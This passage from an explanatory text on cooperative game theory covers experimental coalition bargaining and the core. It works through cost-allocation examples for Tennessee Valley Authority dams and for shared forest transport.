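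In Leng's two games with an empty core, bargaining in the last 15 rounds ended after about 19 seconds on average, faster than in any of the other games. The endless recontracting described in the dispute over the Coase theorem did not occur. Two players usually made a deal and left the third with nothing. The rules made that deal final, so the excluded player had little time to make a better offer and could not break up the pair afterwards.

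Pairs also dominate when the players are identical. In Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), *Equal division among the few*, the game had three players and an empty core, and more than 86% of the coalitions they formed were pairs. Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) let groups of three divide a series of payments by majority and change the agreement as they went along. One player received nothing in two thirds of the payments, and almost half of those payments were equal splits between the other two.

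### Fairness, bargaining costs and missed alternatives

Fairness explains some of these results well, since players who cared only about money would not have given 20 to someone who contributed nothing. Fairness may also explain why strong players are sometimes left out. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which strong bargainers claimed larger shares, which made them less attractive partners. Weak bargainers expected this and turned to each other from the start.

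Many players who shared equally with a partner were willing to leave a third person with nothing. In Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, A and B formed a pair in 520 of 1,200 groups, often with equal shares. Concern for everyone's payoff cannot explain why they left the third player out. Equal division is also an obvious proposal that two people can accept quickly, before someone else makes a better offer.

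The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a weaker version of the core that takes this into account. In his equal division core, a group blocks only if it could make all its members better off by splitting its own worth equally. In game 6, (50, 50, 20) passes this test. Players A and C receive 70 and could earn 90 as a pair, but an equal split would give A only 45, less than the 50 A already has. Of the 100 three-way agreements outside the core in games 6 to 10, 55 pass Selten's test, so it explains many of the departures. Another 37 are equal divisions among all three players, which fail the test in these games.

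Funaki and colleagues explain their results by adding a bargaining cost to the theory of stable sets. A player with half of a pair's earnings may not think a slightly larger share is worth negotiating again. This helps explain why pairs hold together, but a cost of leaving should also protect agreements among all three players. In game 5, a charge of about 7 on any pair that left would be enough to make some division of the 120 stable. Only 26 of 120 groups reached a three-way agreement, so most players apparently did not regard a deal between two as costly.

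Players may also overlook some of their alternatives. Shinoda and Funaki told everyone the worth of every group, yet the players largely ignored the weakest pair, B and C. To avoid being left out, player C often offered A so much that B and C would both have earned more by forming a pair and splitting its worth equally. In *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022), people played glove games with simulated partners, and the coalitions matched the core's predictions in only about 42% of 62 games. Because the partners were computer programs, fairness towards other people is a less likely explanation for the mismatches.

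### Dam costs in the Tennessee Valley

Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate what each group could achieve alone. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, faced this problem in the 1930s because its dams served navigation, flood control and power generation together. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* explains that the 1933 Act creating the agency made it responsible for allocating the costs among these purposes. A larger charge to power meant the agency had to earn more from electricity.

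Heaney and Straffin (1981), in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, connect this work with the core and the nucleolus. The players are the three purposes, and the cost of a group is the cost of a dam system that serves only the purposes in it. The economist Joseph Ransmeier published the estimates in 1942. In thousands of dollars, they were:

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Navigation (N) | 163,520 |
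| Flood control (F) | 140,826 |
| Power (P) | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 |
| Flood control and power | 367,370 |
| All three | 412,584 |

Three separate systems would have cost 554,442, so a joint system saved 141,858. A stable division of the bill must meet these conditions, where y is the payment charged to each purpose:

- y_N + y_F + y_P = 412,584
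- y_N ≤ 163,520, y_F ≤ 140,826 and y_P ≤ 250,096
- y_N + y_F ≤ 301,607
- y_N + y_P ≤ 378,821
- y_F + y_P ≤ 367,370

The limits on pairs set a minimum share for each purpose. If the combined share of navigation and flood control is at most 301,607, power's share must be at least 412,584 − 301,607 = 110,977. This is the extra cost of adding power to a system that already serves the other two. The same calculation gives minimums of 45,214 for navigation and 33,763 for flood control.

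One method from the TVA debates charges each purpose its extra cost first. These charges add up to 189,954 and leave a common cost of 222,630. The method divides the common cost in proportion to the difference between what each purpose would cost alone and its extra cost. For navigation, this difference is 163,520 − 45,214 = 118,306. The three differences add up to 364,488, so navigation pays

45,214 + 222,630 × 118,306/364,488 ≈ 117,476.

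Flood control pays 99,157 and power pays 195,951. The next table checks these charges against the conditions.

| Purposes | Charge | Cost of a separate system | Amount saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 117,476 | 163,520 | 46,044 |
| F | 99,157 | 140,826 | 41,669 |
| P | 195,951 | 250,096 | 54,145 |
| N and F | 216,633 | 301,607 | 84,974 |
| N and P | 313,427 | 378,821 | 65,394 |
| F and P | 295,108 | 367,370 | 72,262 |

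Every group pays less than its own system would cost, so the division is stable. It would remain stable even if each separate system cost 17% less than the engineers estimated. That margin matters because nobody had built these systems, so their costs were hypothetical.

However, the core does not settle the main dispute. Power's share could be anywhere from 110,977 to 250,096, and even an equal charge of 137,528 for each purpose would be stable. The core conditions do rule out charging the whole common cost to power, because its share would then be 333,607, far more than the cost of a separate power system.

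The TVA later used a simpler rule. It charged each purpose its direct costs and divided the common cost according to how much more than those direct costs a single-purpose alternative would cost. For the 16 dams operating in June 1945, navigation and flood control each bore about 30% of the common cost and power about 40%. The rule accounts for the cost of serving each purpose alone but not the cost of serving two together. With Ransmeier's figures, a 30–30–40 split of the common cost would also be stable, with power paying about 200,000.

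*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) points out that a large change in how the agency divided the common cost had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total cost. In Ransmeier's figures, the common cost is 54% of the total, so moving a tenth of it from one purpose to another would change their shares of the total by about 5 percentage points each.

Navigation and flood control could not leave the project, so here the conditions test whether some users subsidize others. If power paid more than 250,096, electricity customers would be covering costs unrelated to supplying electricity.

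### Sharing timber transport

Companies that share transport can leave the arrangement. Frisk, Göthe-Lundgren and colleagues (2010), in *Cost Allocation in Collaborative Forest Transportation*, studied eight forest companies that could drive less by supplying one another's mills. If one company has timber in the north and a mill in the south, and another has the reverse, each can deliver to the other's mill, which is closer to its timber.

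When a transport plan treats timber as divisible and costs are proportional to the quantities moved, a stable division always exists, for the same reason as in market games. If the plan must use whole trucks with fixed costs, a stable division may not exist, as in the taxi example. Companies may then need to run the full test on their own data, and each has to reveal enough about its costs and deliveries for the others to trust the worths.
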